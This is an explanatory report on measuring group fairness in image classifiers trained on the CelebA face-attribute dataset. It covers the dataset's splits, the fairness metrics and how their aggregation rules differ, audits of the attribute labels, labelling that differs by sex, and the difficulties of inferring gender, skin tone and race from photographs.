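# Group fairness of image classifiers trained on CelebA face attributes

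## CelebA, face-attribute classifiers and the measures of group fairness

Group fairness concerns whether a classifier works equally well for different groups of people. Researchers often study it in image classifiers using CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes/no labels such as "Blond Hair", "Smiling", "Eyeglasses" and "Male". They choose one label for the classifier to predict, called the target attribute, and another to divide the people into groups, called the protected attribute, which is usually "Male". They then train a network on part of the collection and compare its errors across groups on the rest.

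### The dataset

Liu, Luo and colleagues, then at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, introduced CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). The paper appeared at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2015, the year most later work gives for the dataset. They took the images from CelebFaces, an existing face-recognition collection, so they knew which photographs showed the same person. An unnamed "professional labeling company" marked 40 attributes and five landmark points on each face, producing more than eight million attribute labels. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes the labellers as paid adult participants. CelebA has one label per attribute for each image, with no record of disagreement, and some of the labels are wrong.

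MMLAB's project page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, reports that the dataset contains images of 10,177 people. The page limits use to non-commercial research and states that the images came from the internet and do not belong to MMLAB.

Liu and colleagues split CelebA by person. The official training set has 162,770 images of the first eight thousand or so people, the validation set has 19,867 images of another thousand, and the test set has 19,962 images of the last thousand. Without this separation, a network can score well on a test photograph because it saw the same face, with the same hair, in training. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, instead divided the images at random in the proportions 8:1:1, which puts photographs of the same celebrity in both the training and test sets.

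Fairness researchers adopted CelebA mostly for practical reasons. To measure a gap between groups, they need both the correct label and the group for each image, and most photo collections provide only the label. CelebA provides both, and with "Male" as the protected attribute, its other 39 attributes can serve as targets without further labelling. It is free and large enough to train a deep network. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two main programming frameworks for neural networks, offer ready-made loaders for it.

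CelebA also let researchers test whether fairness methods devised for tables worked with deep networks, and they had few other datasets for this. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) counted the datasets used in 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021. Adult, a table of answers to a 1994 US census survey, appeared in 118 articles, and COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants, in 81. CelebA came seventh with 16. Only nine datasets appeared in ten or more articles, and CelebA was the only image dataset among them.

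As Liu and colleagues note, professional photographers took CelebA's pictures, so they differ from those ordinary people take with their phones. The "Male" label records how a labeller read a photograph, not the person's gender. ("Women" and "men" below are shorthand for images without and with that label.) Some targets can't be used to compare the sexes. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that 99.96% of the 6,642 training images with a moustache also carry the "Male" label, which leaves two or three moustached women, too few to estimate any error rate. The popular targets, above all blond hair, are much more common in one sex but have enough examples of both to estimate error rates.

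### How an attribute classifier works

The usual classifier is a convolutional neural network, which passes the image through many layers of small filters. Each filter slides across its input and responds to a local pattern. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to larger structures such as a fringe or a pair of glasses. The most common design in this literature is ResNet, which uses shortcut connections to add a block's input back to its output. This keeps networks with many layers trainable. The number in names such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 is the number of layers. Many researchers start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects, and continue training it on faces.

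At the end of the network stands a list of numbers that summarises the image, 2,048 of them in a ResNet-50. A final layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers for each attribute $k$ and gives a score $f_k(x)$ for image $x$. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f_k(x)}}$$

The classifier outputs "yes" when the probability passes a threshold, normally one half. During training, the cross-entropy loss measures how far the probabilities lie from the labels $y_k$, which are 1 for yes and 0 for no:

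$$L(x) = -\sum_k \big[\, y_k \log p_k(x) + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k(x)) \,\big]$$

The loss is large for a confident wrong answer and almost zero for a confident right one. The training program draws a mini-batch of images, averages their losses, adjusts every weight in the network slightly to lower that average, then repeats with the next batch. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used batches of 128 images, so one pass through CelebA takes 1,272 steps. This procedure is known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and this report calls it ordinary training. It counts every image equally, regardless of group.

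The sum over $k$ can run over all 40 attributes or over just one. In *Improving Evaluation of Facial Attribute Prediction Models*, Lingenfelter and Hand used a single ResNet-18 for all 40, with cross-entropy loss and batches of 256, and came close to the best results as of 2021, even though competing systems were much more elaborate. A single network takes less computation than 40 separate ones because the attributes share all layers but the last. Fairness studies more often train a network for one target, as Sagawa and colleagues did for blond hair. This isolates the effect of an intervention, whereas in a shared network an adjustment for blond hair can also change the predictions for the other 39 attributes.

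Attribute papers traditionally report accuracy, the share of right answers, but this measure makes classifiers look better than they are on rare attributes. Liu and colleagues reported 95% for "Mustache" in the original paper. Only 3.9% of the test images have a moustache, so a program that answers "no" to every picture would score 96%. Lingenfelter and Hand argue more generally that high accuracy on a rare attribute may be almost no evidence that the classifier can detect it.

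### The measures

Write $Y$ for the target label, $\hat{Y}$ for the classifier's answer and $A$ for the protected attribute, with $A=1$ for men and $A=0$ for women. A group is all images with one value of $A$. A subgroup is all images that share both a value of $A$ and a value of $Y$, for example blond men. With two groups and a yes/no target there are four subgroups, and two rates per group describe the classifier's behaviour on them. The true positive rate is the share of real yeses that it finds, and the false positive rate is the share of real noes that it wrongly marks as yes:

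$$\mathrm{TPR}_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=a)$$

The demographic parity gap ignores the right answers altogether. It is the difference between the groups in how often the classifier outputs "yes":

$$\big|\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)\,\big|$$

Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the user guide to an open-source fairness library, lists other names for demographic parity, including statistical parity and independence. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. Second, if the outcome being predicted is more common in one group, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor.

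Their alternative compares the groups only among people with the same true label. Equalized odds requires $\mathrm{TPR}_0=\mathrm{TPR}_1$ and $\mathrm{FPR}_0=\mathrm{FPR}_1$. Equal opportunity keeps the first condition and drops the second, so equalized odds implies equal opportunity but not the reverse. The equal-opportunity gap is accordingly

$$\big|\,\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{TPR}_1\,\big|$$

and the equalized-odds gap combines this difference with the matching one for false positives.

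Hardt and colleagues had loans and college admissions in mind, where "yes" is the outcome people want. Neither answer is the desired one when the target is blond hair, so which one counts as "yes" depends only on how someone named the label. Renaming the target "not blond" turns what had been the false positive gap into the equal-opportunity gap.

Two further measures look at the worst case instead of at a difference:

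$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{a} P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=a)$$

$$\text{worst-subgroup accuracy} = \min_{a,\,y} P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=a, Y=y)$$

A group's accuracy is the average of its two subgroups' accuracies, weighted by subgroup size. Worst-group accuracy therefore cannot be lower than worst-subgroup accuracy, and it can be much higher when the least accurate subgroup is small.

All of these measures are "oblivious", Hardt and colleagues' term for measures that depend only on the labels, the classifier's answers and the groups, and not on what is in the picture or how the classifier reached its answer. This makes them easy to compute, but it also means that using them means assuming that CelebA's labels are correct.

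### A worked example: blond hair

Sagawa and colleagues made blond hair the standard target, with "Male" as the protected attribute. They report the size of the training set and of its smallest subgroup, 1,387 blond men. *ExMap* (2024) lists the counts for all four subgroups in each part of the official split, and its training counts match both figures.

| Subgroup | Training | Validation | Test |
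|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| All images | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

About 24% of women and 2% of men in the training set are blond. Blond men make up 0.85% of the images. A batch of 128 contains one on average, and about a third of batches contain none, so blond men contribute very little to the training loss.

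Suppose a classifier labels every blond man non-blond but gets every other image right. It would make 1,387 mistakes on the 162,770 training images, so its accuracy would still be 99.1%. The table below compares it with a perfect classifier and with one that labels every image "not blond". All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the equalized-odds row gives the larger of the two differences.

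| Measure | Perfect | Misses every blond man | Always "not blond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100 | 99.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic parity gap | 22.2 | 24.2 | 0 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 100 | 98.0 | 75.8 |
| Worst-subgroup accuracy | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The demographic parity gap is nearly the same for the perfect classifier and the one that fails all blond men, and it is smallest for the useless classifier, which therefore rates as the fairest. This illustrates the second objection of Hardt and colleagues, that a correct classifier must show a gap because women in CelebA are blond more often than men. Worst-group accuracy is little better at exposing the failure on blond men. The classifier that fails all of them still scores 98.0% on men, because 98% of men are not blond and it classifies those correctly.

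The equal-opportunity and equalized-odds gaps reveal the failure, but they also give a perfect score to the classifier that never labels anyone of either sex as blond. A central criticism in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) is that a constant or random classifier satisfies both conditions perfectly, so a training method can shrink the gap just by making the classifier worse. The paper recommends a measure that improves only when results improve for the worse-served people, and uses worst-group accuracy. For blond hair, worst-subgroup accuracy is stricter, and it is the only measure in the table that clearly shows both bad classifiers to be bad.

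The invented classifier is fairly similar to real ones. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on this task in the ordinary way, and it reached 94.8% accuracy on the whole test set but only 41.1% on its worst subgroup.

### Why published numbers often do not compare

Equalized odds was originally a condition that a classifier either meets or fails, and there are several ways to turn it into a single number. Zietlow and colleagues add the two differences. Fairlearn's function returns the larger one by default and the mean on request. AIF360, a fairness toolkit from IBM, averages the signed differences. Tan and colleagues subtract the mean difference from one and report the result as a percentage, so a higher figure is better.

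*Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example in which an orange group has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2, while a blue group has 0.4 for both. The true positive rates differ by 0.3 and the false positive rates by 0.2.

| Rule | Used by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the differences | Zietlow and colleagues | 0.50 |
| Larger difference | Fairlearn, default | 0.30 |
| Mean difference | Fairlearn, option | 0.25 |
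| Signed mean, blue minus orange | AIF360 | −0.05 |
| One minus the mean, as a percentage | Tan and colleagues | 75 |

The signed version can be misleading. The blue group is worse off on both counts, with a lower true positive rate and a higher false positive rate, but the two differences nearly cancel and the result looks close to fair. One participant in the Fairlearn developers' discussion on GitHub was surprised that AIF360 would allow this, since it defeats the purpose of looking at the two rates separately.

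Some of the rules convert into one another. With two groups and a yes/no target, the sum of the differences is twice their mean. Tan and colleagues report an equalized-odds score of 81.91 for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 that predicts wavy hair on CelebA. That is a mean difference of 18.1 points, or 36.2 as the sum that Zietlow and colleagues use. The larger difference and the signed mean cannot be calculated this way, because they require the underlying rates, which a paper that gives only a single score omits.

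"Worst-group accuracy" has a similar problem, since the name covers two of the measures defined above. Sagawa and colleagues use "group" for what this report calls a subgroup, so their 41.1% is a worst-subgroup figure. Tan and colleagues take the minimum over women and men as wholes, and report 83.8% for ordinary training. The papers also differ in target, split and network, so the higher figure doesn't show that the problem had largely gone away by 2026.

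Results reported for "CelebA, blond hair" do not always come from the same images. *HSFM* (2026) uses one version with the two hair classes balanced and another with the training set cut down to 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men and 100 images from each of the other two subgroups. The second version's validation and test sets hold 100 images per subgroup, so blond men have a quarter of the weight in average test accuracy, compared with less than a hundredth on the official test set.

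Small subgroups also make the figures noisy. The official test set has 180 blond men, so one photograph changes the accuracy for that subgroup by more than half a point. In a second experiment, with more tuning, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-subgroup accuracy of 47.8% for ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points from sample size alone. A three-point difference between two methods on blond men may therefore be due to chance.

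## Audits of the attribute labels

All the fairness measures above assume that CelebA's labels are correct. When a label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as an error, and one that repeats the labeller's mistake counts as correct. Liu and colleagues gave no estimate of the labels' accuracy and did not explain how the company assigned them, so other researchers have had to check them against the pictures.

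### Agreement between annotators

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) first had two annotators independently mark all 40 attributes on 1,000 random CelebA images, looking only at the cropped face. The annotators agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 attributes. They disagreed on 512 images for high cheekbones, 490 for pointy nose and 466 for oval face, about as often as if they had chosen yes or no by coin toss. They disagreed on only three images for eyeglasses, all showing a pair pushed up onto the head.

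The popular fairness targets fall between these extremes. The annotators disagreed on 101 images for blond hair, 141 for smiling, 169 for "Young" and 377 for "Attractive". Blond hair therefore falls below the 95% mark.

High agreement is less impressive for rare attributes. If two people each labeled a random 3% of faces as bald, they would still agree 94% of the time, compared with 98% for the annotators.

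The second test used duplicates. The same photograph often appears on several websites with small edits, and CelebA contains many such copies. Wu and colleagues used a face-recognition network to find very similar pictures of the same person, threw out the near-misses by eye and kept 5,068 pairs. The two labels in a pair should match, yet every attribute had conflicts, from 10 pairs for eyeglasses to 860 for pointy nose. To compare common and rare attributes, the paper divides the conflicts by the number that random labelling would produce:

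$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{N_{\text{conflict}}}{2p(1-p)\,N_{\text{pairs}}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of images labeled "yes". A score of 0 means the labels are perfectly consistent, and 1 means they are no better than random. For pointy nose, $p$ is 0.28, so random labels would conflict in about 2,025 pairs, and the score is 860/2,025, or 0.42. The score is 0.08 for blond hair and 0.005 for "Male".

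The "High Cheekbones" label scores 0.14, which is surprisingly consistent for an attribute on which two careful annotators could not agree. The company's labellers may have been marking something else, such as smiling, which lifts the cheeks. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the "High Cheekbones" and "Smiling" labels. Because labels can be consistently wrong, consistency across the duplicates does not establish how accurate they are.

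### Error rates

For the 12 attributes with high agreement, Wu and colleagues drew at least 500 images with each label value. Two people judged every image and discussed disagreements until they agreed. In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) had asked three evaluators to judge 50 "yes" and 50 "no" images for each of the 40 attributes. The table gives the percentage of labels that each audit found wrong. The "no" figures for 2020 follow from the accuracy and precision that the paper reports.

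| Attribute | "Yes" wrong, 2022 audit | "No" wrong, 2022 audit | "Yes" wrong, 2020 audit | "No" wrong, 2020 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 57.4 | 1.0 | 6 | 8 |
| Wearing Necklace | 55.8 | 5.4 | 20 | 8 |
| Bald | 43.4 | 0.4 | 32 | 0 |
| Wearing Necktie | 30.0 | 1.0 | 28 | 2 |
| Gray Hair | 17.0 | 3.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Wearing Earrings | 17.0 | 8.1 | 12 | 2 |
| Mustache | 9.6 | 7.1 | 6 | 4 |
| Wearing Hat | 5.8 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
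| Male | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0 | 0.4 | 8 | 0 |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 1.6 | 20.9 | 12 | 8 |
| No Beard | 1.2 | 39.2 | 0 | 18 |

(The abstract of the 2022 paper has the two mouth figures the wrong way round. The large error is among mouths labelled closed.)

Most mistakes are labels for features that the auditors could not see. This includes mistakes on "No Beard", where a "no" means that the labeller saw a beard. But the audits differ by 51 points on goatees, which is too much for a sample size of 50 to explain. Wu and colleagues suggest that the facial-hair attributes are ambiguous when the hair is short. They also suspect that the company saw the full photographs. If so, a correct label for a necktie would count as an error when the necktie is below the edge of the cropped face. Terhörst and colleagues describe their figures as indicators that reflect three people's opinions.

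Terhörst and colleagues estimated that CelebA's labels are 85% accurate across all 40 attributes, using a sample in which half the images were labeled "yes". Because of that balance, the 15% error rate doesn't carry over to the full dataset. The Bald labels, for example, are 84% accurate in the sample but more accurate in the full dataset, because very few people in CelebA are bald and almost all the "no" labels are right.

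Other audits count images with at least one mistake. Lingenfelter, Davis and Hand estimate in *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) that at least a third of all images have one. With 40 labels per image, an error rate of 1% per label would produce this if the mistakes were independent. They also conclude that several attributes are labelled too inconsistently to be predicted reliably. In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022), Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues checked a handful of attributes on 100 random images and found mistakes in 15 of the images, which suggests about 30,000 such images in the whole dataset. Because the sample is small, the true number could be from about 19,000 to 47,000.

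The same paper offers a faster way to find mistakes. A network predicts the labels of images it has not trained on, and people then review the images whose recorded labels it assigns the lowest probability. Of the 100 images with the least likely labels, 67 had a wrong label. Speth and Hand built an earlier search of this kind in *Automated Label Noise Identification for Facial Attribute Recognition*. Searches that rely on a network's predictions miss any mistakes the network has learned to reproduce.

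For blond hair, Terhörst and colleagues found 3 wrong labels among the 50 "yes" images and 3 among the 50 "no" images. They did not report men separately, but even a tiny error rate could matter for men because those labelled non-blond outnumber those labelled blond by 48 to 1 in the training set. If the labellers had wrongly marked 1% of non-blond men as blond, nearly half of the men labelled blond would not be blond. Worst-subgroup accuracy on this task would then largely measure how well a classifier reproduces labelling errors.

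### Cleaning the mouth labels

Wu and colleagues then corrected one attribute, "Mouth Slightly Open", for the whole dataset. They labelled the official test set by hand and trained several classifiers on random parts of it. The classifiers voted on the remaining images, and the team sorted these into piles by how closely the votes agreed. People checked a sample from each high-agreement pile and accepted the pile if its error rate was low enough. Small piles with less agreement were labelled by hand, and large ones went to another round. The team stopped when the estimated error fell below 5%. By then, people had labelled 60,858 images, or 30% of CelebA. The team dropped 166 unusable images and set aside 797 in which something, such as a microphone, hid the mouth.

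The cleaning raised the number of mouths labeled open from 97,942 to 127,932, so at least 29% of the "closed" labels must have changed, more than the 21% in the audit. One possible reason is that the written definition used for the cleaning counts a mouth as open when there is a straw or cigarette between the lips.

The team then trained four network designs on each version of the labels. Accuracy was about 94% for networks trained and tested on the original labels, and 95.2% to 95.5% for those trained and tested on the cleaned labels. Training on either version and testing on the other lowered accuracy to 85% or 86%.

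For fairness research, the 94% accuracy on the original labels matters more than the gain from cleaning, which Wu and colleagues emphasise. The cleaning changed about 15% of all the labels. If those mistakes had been random, the networks could not have predicted them, and accuracy on the original labels would have stayed near 85%. The networks had evidently learned to reproduce most of the mistakes, which counted as correct answers on the original test labels.

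### Labels that depend on sex

Labelling errors matter most for group fairness when labellers treat the groups differently. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, checked for this before testing a training method that uses generated faces. They examined sets of examples for 26 attributes, each present in between 1% and 99% of each sex, and sorted the attributes into three classes.

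| Class | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Inconsistently labelled | Big Lips, Big Nose, Oval Face, Pale Skin, Straight Hair, Wavy Hair |
| Gender-dependent | Arched Eyebrows, Attractive, Bushy Eyebrows, Pointy Nose, Receding Hairline, Young |
| Gender-independent | Blond Hair, Black Hair, Gray Hair, Brown Hair, Bangs, Smiling, Mouth Slightly Open, High Cheekbones, Narrow Eyes, Bags Under Eyes, Chubby, Eyeglasses, Wearing Hat, Wearing Earrings |

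An attribute is inconsistently labelled if the researchers often disagreed with its labels and could not tell the "yes" images from the "no" images. It is gender-dependent if the labellers seem to have used a different standard for each sex. As an example, the researchers show three men labelled "Young" who look older than three women labelled not young. Some gender-independent attributes, such as wearing earrings, are still more common in one sex.

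A classifier that judged age by one standard for everybody would miss many of the men labelled "Young", and it would be scored as less fair because of the resulting gap between men and women. To match the labels, it has to take sex into account. The evaluators in the audit by Terhörst and colleagues also found that the label was applied generously, since they rejected 24 of the 50 "Young" images but only one of the 50 "not young" images.

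An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had an average equal-opportunity gap of 25.7 points on the gender-dependent attributes, 21.5 on the inconsistent ones and 16.7 on the gender-independent ones. Labelling men and women by different standards would produce this pattern, although the classes also differ in how unevenly the attributes are split between the sexes. The attributes were sorted into classes by eye, with no agreement scores, and parts of the sorting now look doubtful. The gender-independent class was supposed to have reasonably consistent labels, yet it includes high cheekbones, on which the annotators in the later audit agreed no more often than chance.

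Park and He examined the "Attractive" label by sorting the other labels into bundles of attributes that tend to occur together and assigning each image to the bundle it matched best. Among women, the share labelled attractive fell from 75% in a bundle with youth, make-up and jewellery to 6% in one with facial hair, signs of ageing and weight. Among men, it fell from 28% to 10%. The size of the difference is uncertain because few women belong to the second bundle. The comparison also can't show that labellers would have judged the same face differently. It does show that women can be labelled attractive at a high rate overall and still have a much steeper drop than men when they depart from one look.

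### How label errors create or hide a gap

Suppose a test set contains 500 smiling women and 500 smiling men, and all the women's labels are correct.

In the first case the classifier is perfect, but the labellers marked 100 unsmiling men as smiling. In the second case the classifier finds 450 of the women's smiles but only 360 of the men's. The labellers and the classifier missed the same 100 faint smiles on men.

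| | Women's true positive rate | Men's true positive rate | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, correct labels | 500/500 = 100% | 500/500 = 100% | 0 |
| Case 1, recorded labels | 500/500 = 100% | 500/600 = 83% | 17 |
| Case 2, correct labels | 450/500 = 90% | 360/500 = 72% | 18 |
| Case 2, recorded labels | 450/500 = 90% | 360/400 = 90% | 0 |

The second case is more worrying for CelebA because the training and test labels come from the same company. A network can learn the labellers' consistent mistakes and still score well on test labels that contain the same mistakes, as happened with the mouths.

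Training for fairness on such labels can make a classifier worse. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, constructed an example with two groups, one with correct labels and one with a quarter of its labels wrong. When they required equal true positive rates on the recorded labels, the resulting classifier had a rate of 50% for both groups. Measured against the correct labels, it found 67% of the positives in the badly labelled group and 50% in the other. Without the requirement, the rates would have been 67% and 100%, so the constraint halved the rate for the correctly labelled group without improving the other's. This is a toy example with four types of person, so it proves that the problem can occur but gives little evidence of how often it does.

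### Correcting for label bias

If researchers know how often the labellers err in each group, they can build this into training. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, do so with a short logic program placed between the network and the recorded labels. Let $h(x)$ be the network's probability that the true answer is yes. For group $a$, let $m_a$ be the chance that a labeller misses a true yes, and $w_a$ the chance that a labeller wrongly marks a true no as yes. The probability of a recorded yes is then

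$$P(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid x) = h(x)\,(1-m_a) + \big(1-h(x)\big)\,w_a$$

Training fits this probability, instead of $h(x)$, to the recorded labels. Suppose labellers miss 30% of open mouths in some group. A network that assigns probability 1 to a mouth being open then predicts a recorded "yes" with probability 0.7, so a recorded "no" pulls it less strongly towards the wrong answer. After training, the program drops the correction and uses $h(x)$ alone.

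Adriaensen and colleagues used the cleaned mouth labels to test the correction on CelebA. They trained a ResNet-50 on the original labels and tested it on the cleaned ones. Training directly on the cleaned labels improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 10%, and the correction recovered part of that gain. It also moved the demographic parity gaps closer to those in the cleaned data. They grouped the images by the attributes "Smiling", "Blurry" and "High Cheekbones" because the labelling errors were correlated with them. Correcting for all three together worked much better than correcting for one. The experiment is evidence that the correction works on images, but only indirect evidence that it would help with a gap between women and men, because it did not use "Male" as the protected attribute.

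The correction also needs the error rates, and the network cannot learn them reliably along with everything else, because different combinations of classifier and error rates fit the recorded labels equally well. Somebody has to relabel a sample. To estimate one rate to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $\gamma$, the paper gives a sufficient sample size of

$$n \geq \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\gamma}$$

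For a margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, this comes to about 184 images per rate, and there are four rates to estimate for two groups. But a 10-point margin is too wide to be useful where an error rate of 1% could account for half of a subgroup, as with blond men. Even a two-point margin requires about 4,600 images per rate, and CelebA has only 1,749 images labelled as blond men.

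## Defining protected groups from photographs

A fairness gap is a difference in a classifier's results between groups of people, so it depends on the group labels as much as on the target labels. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) notes that fairness researchers often take their groups from anti-discrimination law, which in the United States covers race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, age and disability. CelebA has no race label, but three of its labels come close to items on this list: "Male" for sex, "Young" for age and "Pale Skin" for colour.

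### What the three labels record

CelebA's "Male" label records the gender that annotators perceived in a photograph. *Fairness GAN* (Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) repeats an earlier description of the annotators as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China. The paper then uses "Male" as a protected attribute "without further delving into the social construction of gender".

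The label did very well in the audits, with almost no conflicts between duplicate photographs. But the auditors also worked from photographs, so if a labeller and an auditor both mistake a short-haired woman for a man, the audit counts the label as correct. High agreement means that people read the pictures in the same way, but it is not evidence of how the celebrities would describe themselves.

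In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) found researchers overlooking this distinction when they used gender-recognition software to study social media. Some cited the software's high confidence scores as evidence that it was reliable, but these scores show only that it applies its own categories consistently, not that the categories fit the people. One team, however, compared the output with Twitter profiles. Of the 2,433 users who described themselves with words such as "wife" or "mother", the software labelled 82% as female. Of the 2,033 who used words such as "husband" or "dad", it labelled 86% as male. Some of the mismatches may come from profile pictures that show somebody else, such as the user's child. These rates are for software and don't apply to CelebA's human labellers, but checking any gender label requires the same kind of comparison with self-description.

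The other two labels are weaker. CelebA's labellers seem to have judged men and women by different standards of youth, so a gap between people labelled "Young" and everyone else may partly reflect sex. "Pale Skin" was one of the attributes that Ramaswamy and colleagues found inconsistently labelled, and its "no" group runs from light beige to very dark brown. The label also mixes skin lightness with hue. When Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, used an image generator to make faces more like those labelled pale, both changed.

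### Adding a label for skin colour

Sattigeri and colleagues labeled skin tone by hand, judging one photograph of each celebrity on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale and copying the result to that person's other images. Types I to III (ivory to light brown) became the lighter group and types IV to VI (medium to very dark brown) the darker one. Copying cut the work by a factor of twenty and gave each person one label regardless of lighting, but it also means that each mistake affects about twenty images.

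The new skin-tone label revealed a difference that overall error rates would have hidden. A classifier trained in the usual way to predict "Attractive" was wrong on 18.5% of the darker-skinned group and 19.7% of the lighter-skinned group. But it missed 31% of the darker-skinned people labelled attractive, compared with 19% of the lighter-skinned people. The overall error rates were similar because the classifier also produced fewer false positives for darker-skinned people.

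The Fitzpatrick scale, from dermatology, classifies skin by how it reacts to ultraviolet light, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. The first version had four types, all for white people, and types for brown and darker skin were added later. A portrait doesn't show how a person tans, so researchers who apply the scale to photographs are judging skin colour instead. Thong and colleagues cite evidence that this judgement depends on the annotator's background.

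Thong and colleagues instead calculate skin colour from the pixels. They use a colour system called CIELAB, in which $L^*$ is lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), $a^*$ runs from green to red and $b^*$ from blue to yellow. Tone is $L^*$, and hue is an angle between red (0°) and yellow (90°):

$$h^* = \arctan\left(\frac{b^*}{a^*}\right)$$

They count skin as light when $L^*$ is above 60 and as yellow when $h^*$ is above 55°. The table gives the shares in CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 CelebA images with the skin outlined in each.

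| | Light | Dark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red hue | 47.0% | 19.3% | 66.2% |
| Yellow hue | 27.5% | 6.3% | 33.8% |
| Total | 74.4% | 25.6% | 100% |

Three quarters of the dark group have a red hue, so a classifier could do badly on dark skin with a yellow hue without much effect on the group's average.

An older measure, the individual typology angle, combines lightness and yellowness in one number:

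$$\mathrm{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)$$

Angles above 28° correspond to Fitzpatrick types I to III. Thong and colleagues consider this conversion unreliable because it correlates poorly with expert annotations. The measure also leaves out $a^*$, the red component.

Both calculations measure skin colour as it appears in the photograph, which can differ from the person's own. Suppose a face has $L^*=62$, $a^*=12$ and $b^*=18$. Its hue angle is 56° and its typology angle is 34°, and it counts as light on both measures. If dimmer lighting lowers $L^*$ to 58 and changes nothing else, the typology angle falls to 24° and the same face counts as dark on both. Thong and colleagues accept this because a classifier receives only the colours in the image. Their measure suits testing whether a network makes more mistakes on dark-looking images, but a label for each person, like the one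 Sattigeri and colleagues made, is better for testing whether darker-skinned people get worse results.

### Why a borrowed race classifier is not enough

Fabris and colleagues list other face datasets that do have race labels, including Labeled Faces in the Wild, UTK Face, Racial Faces in the Wild and Diversity in Faces. A researcher could train a race classifier on one of these and run it on CelebA, but the resulting groups would depend heavily on which dataset they picked.

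*One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) tested how far face datasets agree on racial labels. It compared four datasets that use the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, training a ResNet-50 on each and running it on the other three. The network trained on BFW (Balanced Faces in the Wild) matched 90% of the labels on held-out images from its own dataset but only 72% on average on the other three. The drop was much smaller for the network trained on FairFace, from 86% to 81%.

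Khan and Fu measured agreement between the four networks with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.78 on faces labelled Black, 0.73 on East Asian faces, 0.65 on South Asian faces and 0.62 on White faces. In another test, on sets of 27 to 49 photographs, the networks agreed almost perfectly on Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94) but much less on Ethiopians (0.58), Filipinos (0.47) and the Baloch of western South Asia (0.35). Khan and Fu conclude that the categories work best for people who fit a stereotype.

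Some of the disagreement could be ordinary classifier error. To check, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a network on each part. On average, networks trained on parts of the same dataset agreed slightly more than the four original networks did, despite having a third of the training images. This suggests that the rules for assigning race differ somewhat between datasets, though the difference in kappa was only 0.02 to 0.07 and networks trained on one of the four datasets did not fit the pattern.

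They also observed that the networks were most likely to agree that a person labelled White was White if the person was blond. This is a particular problem for CelebA. If researchers used such a network to define racial groups and then measured a blond-hair classifier, hair colour would affect both the target and the group. Blond White people would be more likely than dark-haired White people to be placed in the White group, so the measured gap would partly reflect this sorting.

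### Objections to reading identity from faces

Many critics object to the way researchers assign these categories, even where the labels are consistent. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, examined 92 databases of face images. Thirty-three of them label each image by gender, almost always as male or female, and 15 of those also label race. Only four include an explanation of how annotators assigned gender, and six include one for race. The race categories range from just "Caucasian" and "Moroccan" to a list of seven. Scheuerman and colleagues argue that the databases present these classifications as obvious facts, although somebody had to choose the categories and decide who belonged in each.

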